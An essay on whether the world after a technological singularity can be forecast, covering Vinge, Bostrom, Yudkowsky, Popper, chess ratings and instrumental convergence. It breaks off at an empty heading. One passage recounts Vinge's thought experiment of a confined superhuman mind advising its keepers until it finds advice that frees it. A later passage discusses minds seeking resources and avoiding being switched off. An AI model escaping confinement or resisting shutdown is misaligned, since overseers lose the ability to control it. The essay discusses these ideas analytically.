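# Forecasting past a technological singularity: what can be predicted, and what to assume by default

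## What a forecast assumes, and what a regime change takes away

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which superintelligence, or change driven by it, makes past patterns a poor guide to the future. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Authors differ on which feature defines the event, and more sharply on what anyone can know about what follows. Some hold that nobody can forecast anything beyond that point. Others reply that much will stay predictable, or that how far ahead people can forecast will shrink gradually, without a point where forecasting becomes impossible.

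In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives both as early examples of the concept of a technological singularity. The current use of the word comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and especially from his 1993 essay on the end of the human era. The Long Now Foundation explains that he borrowed the word from physics, where the known laws break down at the centre of a black hole and can no longer be used to predict what happens.

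Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would probably arrive by 2030. That date was beyond most people's plans when he wrote, but it now falls within the term of an ordinary car loan. Anyone who sets a pension contribution or finances a power station acts on some view of the decades after 2030, even if they think Vinge's date is far too early.

### Forecasts, breaks and defaults

A forecast assigns a probability to each range of outcomes. In practice, those probabilities come from a regularity that the forecaster expects to last, such as a growth rate or a seasonal pattern. *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, Pacific Standard's review of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the same point about technology, that a prediction has to start from at least a few stable background assumptions.

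Suppose a loaf of bread costs 100 crowns today in a country with high inflation, where prices have risen by 10 percent a month for two years, with random monthly errors of about 2 percent. If that continues, the loaf will cost 100 × 1.1¹², or about 314 crowns, a year from now. Independent errors accumulate with the square root of the number of months, so the uncertainty after twelve months is about 7 percent, and the price should be between roughly 280 and 350 crowns nine times in ten. The central figure and the width of the range come from the same two years of data.

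Now suppose that the government reforms the currency the next day. In the mildest version, it only removes three zeros from every note, price and wage. After two years of steady decline, what one crown buys jumps a thousandfold overnight. This is a discontinuity, a jump in a measured quantity far above what its earlier trend implied. The forecaster only has to divide her forecast by a thousand, which gives 0.31 new crowns, because everything she knew about inflation still applies.

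In a more serious version, the government also stops printing money to cover its deficit, and inflation falls to half a percent a month. This is a regime change, a change in the process that generates events, after which a model fitted to earlier data no longer holds. After a year the loaf costs about 0.11 new crowns. A forecaster who converted the currency correctly but kept the old inflation rate is wrong by a factor of three. The true price is more than fifteen of her standard deviations from her central figure, outside her stated range, because she based that range only on the noise within the old regime.

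She may no longer be able to forecast the price of bread in crowns, but she can still estimate it in hours of work. If a loaf cost a tenth of an hour's wage before the reform, it probably costs about the same afterwards, because the reform changed the money and not how bread is made. How much a regime change takes away depends on the quantity being forecast, and on whether the regularity behind it depended on what changed.

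She may also know that a reform is coming but nothing about its terms. She should then use her default forecast, which is the probability distribution to hold before adding any specific evidence about the new regime. She could extend the old trend, look up how prices behaved after reforms in other countries, or spread her probability over a very wide range. These methods give quite different answers, and studying the two years of price data more closely won't help her choose between them. But she has to choose if she must sign a one-year contract to supply bread at a fixed price.

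The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions are larger examples. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats them as shifts from one regime of economic growth to another. He adds that people in earlier epochs might have thought it preposterous for the world economy to double several times within one lifetime, which people today consider ordinary. Even with excellent records, a careful forecaster in 1700 would have had no data from the industrial regime that followed.

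### Several claims under one word

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. They include exponential growth of technology, the emergence of superintelligence, and the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Another, progress that becomes infinite in finite time, has few if any defenders. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, people have used the term inconsistently and the AI alignment community no longer uses it much.

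The most useful distinction comes from Bostrom's contribution to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which Hanson gathered comments from scientists and futurists in 1998. Bostrom split Vinge's idea into three claims: technological development will at some point become extremely fast (verticality), machines smarter than humans will exist (superintelligence), and nobody can know what the world after the singularity will be like (unpredictability). Bostrom stressed that the last claim is a strong one, because it means that such knowledge is impossible, not just that people do not have it yet.

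Some of the three claims could hold without the others. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, but without superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by present standards but no singularity, because humans would need years to solve the design problems. In his reply, Vinge agreed that such a world would not reach a singularity, and expected its progress to level off as the tools grew too complex for their makers. Vinge regarded Verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Bostrom was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two claims were true, and he thought it unfortunate that people had built it into the definition. He considered it a purely verbal question whether a singularity would have occurred if only Unpredictability failed, but he thought the question worth settling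 to avoid misunderstandings.

Each claim takes something different away from a forecaster. If Verticality holds, a rate fitted to past decades will give her the wrong dates for inventions, though she may still know roughly which ones depend on which others. If superintelligence arrives, she can no longer assume that human minds do the inventing, which is a regime change in the strict sense. Unpredictability is a stronger claim than either, because if it is true, she cannot find any new regularity to replace the old ones.

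Vinge used "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He denied that anything had to become infinite. Physicists treat singularities in much the same way. According to an essay from the Institute for Advanced Study, when a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws or regularities are sure to set in, but the failure reveals nothing else about them. Sandberg quotes a similar view from work on growth models, in which a mathematical singularity foreshadows a "change of regime". On this reading, a singularity is mainly evidence that a model has left the range in which it applies, which leaves open whether a better model exists.

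The philosopher Thorstad uses the word "discontinuity" more loosely. He describes the singularity as a basic break in history, after which humanity's future depends mostly on its dealings with artificial agents. In the terms of the bread example, that is a regime change, because it can happen without a jump in any particular quantity.

### Three schools and the forecasts they permit

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) grouped advocates, rather than claims, into schools. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim, and the difference between them matters a good deal for forecasting.

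The core claim of the school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that people underestimate future change. They expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up. A quantity that doubles every two years grows thirty-two-fold in ten, while someone who expects the first two years' gain to repeat would predict only sixfold growth. The school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when it will reach a given threshold. Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045, according to a summary on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI. In this view, the same curve continues through the singularity, so the world may become unrecognisable without any regime change in the process that produces it. Forecasts past the singularity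 then depend on whether the curve lasts.

Yudkowsky, like Good, belongs to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence will speed up its own improvement. The strong claim adds a condition, borrowed from nuclear fission, that each improvement must trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers an average of k others and k is below one, the cascade adds up to 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting the first. That is two when k is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. If k is above one, the total has no limit, and the process runs until something outside it, such as a physical constraint, stops it.

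A forecaster who accepts the strong claim can therefore still predict the direction of change and roughly where it leads, which is to minds far more powerful than human ones. She can no longer predict the timescale, because progress would move at the speed of transistors once human neurons stopped setting the pace. She would also struggle to tell beforehand whether k was 0.99 or 1.01, because the early steps would look nearly the same even though the two values lead to entirely different outcomes.

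Vinge represents the third school, the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that improving on those brains will create a future different in kind from anything ordinary gadgets bring. The Alignment Forum's *Event Horizon Thesis* likewise describes the result as unlike that of any other technological advance. The strong claim is that only someone as smart as a superintelligence could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. The strong claim rules out forecasting that future, but the core claim leaves plenty of room for it, since a strange world can still have likely and unlikely features. In 1998, Vinge found the milder version very credible and said his intuition still favoured the strong one, although he had no decisive argument for it.

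If a forecast is a probability distribution, "absolutely unpredictable" can mean at most that no available distribution beats an uninformed guess. But someone still has to specify that guess, and different people will choose different ones. Even a convinced member of the event horizon school therefore needs a default forecast, and arguably needs it more than anyone else, because they believe nothing can improve on it.

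Yudkowsky complained that people mix the schools together. He argued that their core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of AI smarter than humans. The forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim because it tries to predict what a superhuman mind will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would be faster than the old curve once smarter AI took over the work. So a person who cites Kurzweil for the date of the singularity and Vinge for its unpredictability combines two views that disagree about whether forecasting works.

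### When, how suddenly, and what follows

The confusion arises partly because the schools concentrate on different questions. Accelerating change mainly concerns when the break comes, the intelligence explosion mainly concerns how sudden it is, and the event horizon concerns what follows. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

An answer published by Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, treats the date and the duration separately. Its author gives real credence to roughly human-level machine intelligence arriving in a couple of decades, in many decades and in centuries, but expects the further step to superintelligence to be much quicker, taking weeks or hours in one scenario. A very wide distribution over the date is therefore compatible with a narrow one over the duration. In the 1998 debate, Hanson wrote in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* that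 he and Vinge disagreed about timing, since most people would accept over a billion years the kind of transformation that Vinge thought likely within a few years. In a reply that Hanson (1998) passed on to the list in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge wrote that his claims about superhuman intelligence did not specify the form of the post-human world.

Whether a change is sudden depends on what one measures. Sandberg formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence grows along a straight line, a + bt, while human intelligence stays constant. Observers are poor at telling apart levels far below their own, so the intelligence they perceive grows roughly as e^(a + bt). Over five equal steps of real progress, with the exponent rising from 0 to 5, the last step adds more to the perceived level than the first four together, so observers report a jump even though the machines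 improved steadily. The sketch is only an illustration, with an exponential chosen for convenience, but it shows that two honest observers can disagree about whether a discontinuity took place.

A sudden event can also be foreseeable. On 1 January 1960, France replaced a hundred old francs with one new franc, so a franc bought a hundred times as much as it had the day before. The government had announced the change a year earlier, so shopkeepers could work out the new prices in advance.

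Gradual change can escape notice just as easily. The film *Back to the Future Part II*, made in 1989 and set partly in 2015, has flying cars, but as Pacific Standard points out, it also has pay phones and fax machines. Pay phones disappeared over many years as mobile phones spread, not on a single date. A comedy is not a forecast, and the filmmakers may have kept pay phones because audiences would recognise them. Still, they left out this gradual change while including flying cars, which have yet to arrive.

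## Vinge's argument that the future beyond superhuman minds is unknowable

Vinge first ran into this problem while writing fiction. Early in his career he offered the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a human being with superhuman intelligence. Campbell rejected it, writing, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can describe a spaceship he could never build, but to show a superhuman mind at work he has to come up with its thoughts using only his own mind.

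Vinge later turned this difficulty into a claim about the real future. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and set out the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The dictionary entry *Singularity* quotes the main passage, in which he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". He added that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to recognise the world.

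Vinge sometimes put the claim less strongly. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". Looking back in 2001, he called the future only "in some sense unknowable", because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. In slides for a talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) wrote that what follows the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that people had still learned nothing more about what the world would be like after the singularity.

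### The premises of the 1993 essay

The fullest version of the argument is a paper that Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will then drive progress, which will become much faster.
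3. They will also create still more intelligent minds, in less and less time.
4. The new regime will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.
5. People forecast with models that they have drawn from the human past.
6. They must therefore discard those models, and they cannot know what will follow.

Vinge left the fifth step unstated, but the conclusion needs it.

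Vinge saw four ways to create superhuman minds: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biology. Having several routes made him more confident that it would happen. Three of them depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He used that trend to estimate the date, saying he would be surprised if superhuman minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is consistent with his argument that such trends must be discarded after the singularity, because he extrapolated only up to that point, before the process behind the trend had changed.

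He also described how this premise could fail. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, the smaller gap would take about 20 years to close and the larger one about 66. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was real, the singularity might never come, because hardware performance would level off once the design work became too complex for people to automate.

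Vinge supported the claim that progress would speed up by comparing humans with animals. A species that adapts by natural selection has to try out each variation in the world, and the failures die. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, and Vinge thought this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A mind that could run such simulations much faster would gain a similar advantage over humans.

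In 2010 he used the comparison for a different purpose, saying that the rise of humankind had been unknowable to the animals that came before. This argument is weaker because no earlier animal could make a forecast, so their failure is little evidence of how well a species with physics, arithmetic and written records would do. A dog can also usually predict when its owner will feed it, even though it can't understand much of what its owner does. Vinge could fairly reply that the dog learned this from years of living with its owner, while people before the singularity have no experience of living with superhuman minds.

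By then he also thought that the Cambrian explosion might be a closer precedent. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex life forms appeared over some millions of years, and he expected as much variety and change within decades. If the comparison holds, the future is hard to foresee both because some minds will be very intelligent and because there may be so many kinds of them.

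### What the forerunners and the novelists add

Vinge quoted two forerunners, but neither argued, in the words he quoted, that the future would be unknowable. Von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity" comes from an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), where it directly follows a worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. The remark suggests only that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

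Ulam also described von Neumann as an active forecaster who used his knowledge of history to form expectations through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a mathematical function beyond the region where it is already known, and a singularity can block the extension. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War proved right. After the war, he mistakenly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once.

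Vinge thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb. He took the premise of ever better minds from Good's intelligence explosion. Good had called the first superhumanly intelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge accepted the intelligence explosion but rejected the hope of docility, writing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Although Vinge built on Good's premise, Good's "last invention" claim is itself a forecast about the world that these minds would create.

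Vinge's evidence for unknowability came from writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. More and more of them, he wrote, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once put the things they couldn't imagine millions of years in the future, but now even an empire confined to the solar system seemed to belong to an era they could not describe. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Vinge, reported that many leading authors would not speculate more than 20 years ahead.

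In Reactor's *The Stars Are Not Too Far*, Vinge explained that some writers get around the problem of an unknowable future by inventing reasons why the singularity never happens or does not matter to their space stories. In his own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the laws of nature limit how intelligent a mind can become in each region of the galaxy.

The novelists' difficulty is good evidence that people cannot imagine a superhuman mind's thoughts in detail, but much weaker evidence about quantities that don't depend on those details. Novelists need particulars, such as what a character plans and how she explains it to a friend, whereas someone deciding whether to finance a power station needs only the probability that demand for electricity will exceed a certain level.

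### Fast minds and different minds

How far human experience can serve as a guide also depends on what kind of superhuman mind appears. Vinge distinguished between kinds of superhuman mind in a dispute over safety with the engineer Eric Drexler, who had suggested that people could confine such machines and inspect their results before using them. Vinge replied by imagining a person locked in a house and asked for advice by masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master takes one minute to consider a suggestion, the prisoner has what feels like nearly two years to prepare the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find advice that would also set him free.

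Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster than a human weakly superhuman. At a millionfold speed, it would live through about 19,000 years in one week of outside time, and he expected it to burn out within a few weeks. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say exactly what. He used the example of a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. In the NASA version, he added that a dog mind might be another matter if someone had first "cleverly rewired" it, which suggests he thought a mind's structure mattered as well as its speed. He dropped that remark from the version he revised for the *Whole Earth Review*.

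The argument for unknowability depends heavily on strongly superhuman minds. A weakly superhuman mind would still be a human mind, and a forecaster could think of its work as thousands of years of human research done in a week. She would probably get the dates badly wrong and could not guess most of the discoveries, but her knowledge of human motives and mistakes would still help her.

With strong superhumanity, that knowledge may no longer apply, but Vinge still made several predictions. In *Technological Singularity*, the revised version, Vinge (1993) predicted that strongly superhuman beings would communicate at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech or writing. Pieces of a self could then merge or exist in several copies, and self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concluded that the new era would not fit ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging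 minds with only slow connections between them.

Vinge is fairly precise here about which models would fail. Economics, law and most of ethics count persons. If persons can merge and divide, a forecast of wages per head, for instance, loses its meaning. Yet Vinge believed that some notions of ethics would survive, perhaps with rules that separate self from others by how fast they exchange information. He also held that the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, which assumes that some guesses about that world are better than others.

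### Predicting a superintelligence without being one

Later writers supplied the support that the last step of Vinge's argument lacks. According to the Alignment Forum, if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. You are not one, so you cannot always predict what it would do.

The argument depends on the word "always". It proves that a human forecaster must get some of the superintelligence's acts wrong, but not that she can do no better than chance, which is what complete unknowability would mean. If the superintelligence chooses among twenty possible acts on each of a hundred occasions, blind guessing would be right about five times. A forecaster who was right sixty times would be far from matching the superintelligence, but her forecasts would still be useful. The Alignment Forum also concedes that the argument leaves room for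 some predictions.

The argument also ignores how long a prediction takes. If a mind is only weakly superhuman, a patient person could in principle work through its reasoning step by step and reach the same decision. If it thought a million times faster than she did, she would need almost two years to work through each minute of its thought. Contrary to Vinge's argument, she could work out what the mind would do, but only long after it had acted.

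The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy formalized the same idea in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defined unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take to achieve its objectives, even when its final goals are known. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

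The proof rests on the definition and two assumptions: that anyone who can predict a decision could also have made it, and that anyone who makes the same decisions is equally intelligent. Both are reasonable for someone who predicts every decision in every field before it happens, but they fail for someone who predicts only some decisions. A person can correctly predict that a doctor will prescribe an antibiotic without being a doctor, and doesn't need to be superintelligent to know that a superintelligence would add two and two to get four.

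Yampolskiy accepts this limit. He writes that unpredictability does not rule out statistical predictions that beat chance, and he suggests measuring the degree of unpredictability by how much an observed act changes the predictor's beliefs. Under the usual formula, if a forecaster considers twenty acts equally likely, her surprise at seeing which one occurs is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If she had given that act a probability of 60 percent, her surprise would be only about 0.7 bits. His proof implies that her surprise cannot be zero every time, but it gives no reason to expect 4.3 bits rather than 0.7.

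Yampolskiy's examples are Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaZero, programs that outplayed the best humans at particular games. Their developers did not know which move each would make, which fits his claim. But these programs could do almost nothing else, and their developers far exceeded them in general intelligence. So a program can be hard to predict without being smarter overall than its developers. Yampolskiy also invokes Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program has a given non-trivial behaviour, but the theorem applies to programs regardless of how intelligent they are.

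He cites one result that is evidence against this view. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied processes whose details nobody can work out faster than by running them, and found that some become predictable when described more coarsely. They studied only simple grids of cells, so the result may not carry over to minds.

### Popper's older argument

The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar conclusion without assuming superhuman minds. He argued against historicism, the view that social science should predict history by discovering the laws or trends behind it. *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), the Spanish edition of Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, includes the 1957 preface, which gives his argument in five steps. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will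 grow. So nobody can predict the future course of history, there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism fails.

Popper considered the claim about knowledge decisive. He argued that if knowledge grows, people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates the point with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

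Popper found this convincing but did not regard it as a proof. For a proof, he referred to other work, in which he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He extended this to societies of predictors, which he said cannot foresee their own future states of knowledge.

Popper used Marx as his example of a failed prophet. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, adds Malthus, who expected population growth and limited resources to bring mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and managing land. McDonough also argues that Marx helped defeat his own forecast, because capitalists could read his books and correct the faults he had predicted would ruin them.

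Popper limited his claim to developments that new knowledge may influence, and history can depend strongly on knowledge without depending on it entirely. He expressly allowed predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions, as in economics. McDonough finds another gap in the argument, which starts from a premise about human knowledge in general but relies on a decisive premise about scientific knowledge. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, in his review *Historical Laws*, thought it premature to announce that historicism had collapsed.

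Forecasters can also predict that knowledge will grow without predicting what it will contain. An investor may have good reason to expect cheaper solar panels in ten years without knowing which material will make them cheaper, since knowing that would mean she had already made the discovery herself.

Popper argued that predicting tomorrow's discovery in full would mean making it today. The later argument about superintelligence similarly holds that anyone who could predict a superior mind's every decision would be able to decide as well as it does. But Popper's limit applies to every period in which knowledge grew, including periods when useful forecasting was possible. In 1900 nobody could have described penicillin, yet a life insurer could estimate the next year's deaths among its customers well enough to set its premiums. New medical knowledge had little time to affect the next year's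 deaths, but it greatly changed those of fifty years later.

If superhuman minds made knowledge grow a thousand times faster, fifty years of discoveries would take about 18 days. A forecast that was once reliable for a year might then be useless within hours, for the same reason Popper gave.

Vinge adds a difficulty that Popper's argument did not depend on, that people may never understand a strongly superhuman mind's discoveries, even in hindsight. When penicillin arrived, doctors could learn how to use it and insurers could revise their tables. Because people might not be able to catch up in this way after the singularity, Vinge said in 2010 that it would differ in kind from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture, after which the leading players were still human.

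### What the premises support

Vinge's argument supports a strong but narrow claim, that if strongly superhuman minds arrive, no human will be able to predict all of their decisions in detail and in time to use the predictions. This is close to true by definition, so it would hold even if Vinge were wrong about the dates or the speed of progress.

Vinge's premises also support the weaker but broader claim that if a trend depended on human inventors, its past record is not enough reason to extend it once other minds take over the inventing. Some of these trends may continue, but a forecaster would need a separate reason to expect that. In this sense Vinge was justified in saying that people must discard their models, at least until they have checked what each one assumes.

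The claim that things are "completely unknowable" also requires that everything worth forecasting depend so closely on the decisions of superhuman minds that no human estimate could beat an uninformed guess. If that were true, Vinge's own expectations about minds that merge and divide would be no better than guesses either.

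## What stays predictable about minds smarter than the forecaster

Vinge's critics have looked to five things for forecasts that beat an uninformed guess: the limits of physics and mathematics, the goals of the new minds, the means that almost any goal requires, the values of the people who build the minds, and competition between the minds.

### Limits that apply to every mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen drew on physics and mathematics when he commented on Vinge's idea in 1998. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that machines would come to dominate every area in which people care about being dominant. He thought people could still rule some things out.

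Under special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send a message into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think that nobody can do either. So if a superintelligence on Earth sends instructions to a probe near Alpha Centauri, a little over four light years away, it will wait nearly nine years for a reply. A forecaster can predict this delay without knowing what the instructions would be.

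Physicists can also find new limits in theories they already have. In 1982, two groups noticed that quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof needed only elementary facts known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can learn a lot about what future technologies cannot do without knowing what those technologies will be.

Another of Nielsen's examples is Succinct Circuit Value, a computer science problem in which a computer has to work out the output of a network of logical operations from a compressed description of the network. A description a few hundred bits long could specify more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve the problem efficiently in general. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers. Nobody had proved that, but few experts would expect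 him to be wrong. A superintelligence might find the best possible method, but even that would take impossibly long on descriptions of modest size.

A superintelligence would also face limits on its own forecasts. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, from the size of an atom to the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond 12 bounces. Someone who measured the position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict three or four bounces. Even the best possible forecaster, with a measurement a million times finer, could therefore predict only three or four times as many bounces.

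AI Impacts notes that people can often still predict something about a chaotic system, such as the statistics of its motion. A superintelligence could also influence the path of a pinball while it moves. A good human player can use the flippers to keep the ball out of the hole for a long time without predicting its path twelve bounces ahead.

A forecast that rests only on a well-tested law or a proof holds whatever the superintelligence wants. But such forecasts rule out very little of what people worry about. No law of physics settles whether wages will fall or governments will survive, and Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about how such institutions would evolve. People can also be wrong about the laws. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found some clear goals that no mind could reach, but he warned another commentator that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions.

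### Known goals and unknown moves

A forecaster can say much more if she knows what the superior mind wants. In chess she does, and the Elo rating system turns the difference between two players' ratings into a forecast. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula for player A's expected score against player B, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

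E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 400 points higher than B's, the Elo formula gives A an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or 10/11, per game. A forecaster can therefore expect A to score about ten points over eleven games, perhaps from ten wins and a loss or nine wins and two draws, without predicting any of the moves.

The formula is fairly accurate. In games between players with an average rating of about 2,400, Milvang found that White won 69.3 percent and drew 17.3 percent when rated 200 points above Black. White's average score was about 78 percent. The formula, which does not account for the small advantage of moving first, predicts 76 percent.

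The Elo formula, which Arpad Elo devised for human players, also predicts results between programs that no human can match, with only small errors. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg tested it on nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2,900, higher than the world champion's rating at the time. White scored about 5 percentage points more than the formula predicted, compared with 4 points among strong human players. The formula slightly underestimated the stronger program, while among humans it slightly underestimated the weaker player.

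But the programs' ratings came from their earlier games. A new superintelligence would have no such record, so a forecaster might know that it was stronger than any human without knowing by how much. An advantage of 40 rating points gives an expected score of only 56 percent, while one of 4,000 would make victory practically certain.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains why such forecasts are possible with the example of a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn the friend will take, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a different route. He only has to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

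The essay *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as being less sure of a mind's actions but more sure of their result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to chess programs. As people become more confident that a program is strong, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows why forecasting a player's moves is not enough to forecast whether it will win. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves on each turn, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 5 percent because she cannot judge between them. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but she should bet on Deep Blue and against RandomBlue. If two of the twenty moves on each turn would lose the game, RandomBlue has only a 1.5 percent chance of avoiding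 them for forty turns, while Deep Blue will nearly always avoid them because it is trying to win. If a program makes a move she thought was bad, she has probably overlooked something if it was Deep Blue, but the move is probably a blunder if it was RandomBlue.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that none of this was strange. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The objection is fair, and it makes this kind of forecast easier to trust, because such forecasts work for anything that adjusts its actions to produce a particular result. They can still fail, though, since on a freezing night with the windows open, the heating may run continuously without reaching 20°C.

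The forecaster must also know the smarter mind's goal. If Yudkowsky's friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the friend's knowledge of the city would make him more likely to miss it. If a forecaster is wrong about a superintelligence's goal, her forecast will be further off the more capable she believes it is.

Chess is also easier to predict than the wider world because it has a fixed list of legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do, but knows that it will not do anything outside the game. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would have no such list. It might reach its goal by a method the forecaster had never considered, with side effects that matter more to her than the goal does.

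### Means to almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and, later, Bostrom argued that a forecaster can predict some of a mind's behavior without knowing its goal. A machine whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to make paper clips will both do better with more energy and materials, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. Most goals therefore give a mind reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.

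If many different goals favour the same behaviour, a forecaster can be very unsure of a mind's goal and still fairly sure of some of its behaviour. Suppose she considers a thousand goals equally likely, and 900 of them favour gathering more energy. She gives each goal a probability of only 0.1 percent, but gives a 90 percent probability that a mind acting on its goal will favour gathering energy. That figure depends heavily on which goals she included and how she weighted them.

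*Vingean uncertainty* applies the idea to a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. A forecaster, though, has to predict the cables before anyone builds them. She could reasonably predict that a superintelligence would move energy efficiently, but superconductors might seem as crude to it as wooden water pipes do to a modern engineer.

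In 1998, Bostrom combined this reasoning with a physical limit to make a forecast. He expected the superintelligence emerging from the singularity to colonise space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the sphere's edge would be 50 light years away after a century. This prediction is specific enough that it could turn out to be false, even though it concerns a world that Vinge called unknowable.

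Nielsen objected to this line of thought in comments made the same year. He doubted that very intelligent machines would necessarily take over, and pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. A very intelligent being may neither want nor be able to control every part of other people's lives. Nielsen also noted that humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, and that machines might likewise want some niche that people hardly use. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck where people live.

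The example of Feynman is weaker than it looks, because becoming president would have taken most of the time he wanted for physics. A machine that could gain power easily, without neglecting its other aims, would have less reason to hold back. Still, a goal can give a machine a reason to acquire resources without requiring many of them. A machine whose only goal is to prove one theorem by Friday needs enough electricity to last until Friday, and it may gain nothing by taking over a power station. Many chess programs would play better with more computing power but don't try to get it, because they consider only moves on the board. Instrumental convergence therefore gives some reason to expect that a mind with plans for the wider world would tend to seek power and resources, but it is a much poorer guide to how much it would seek.

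### The builders' values

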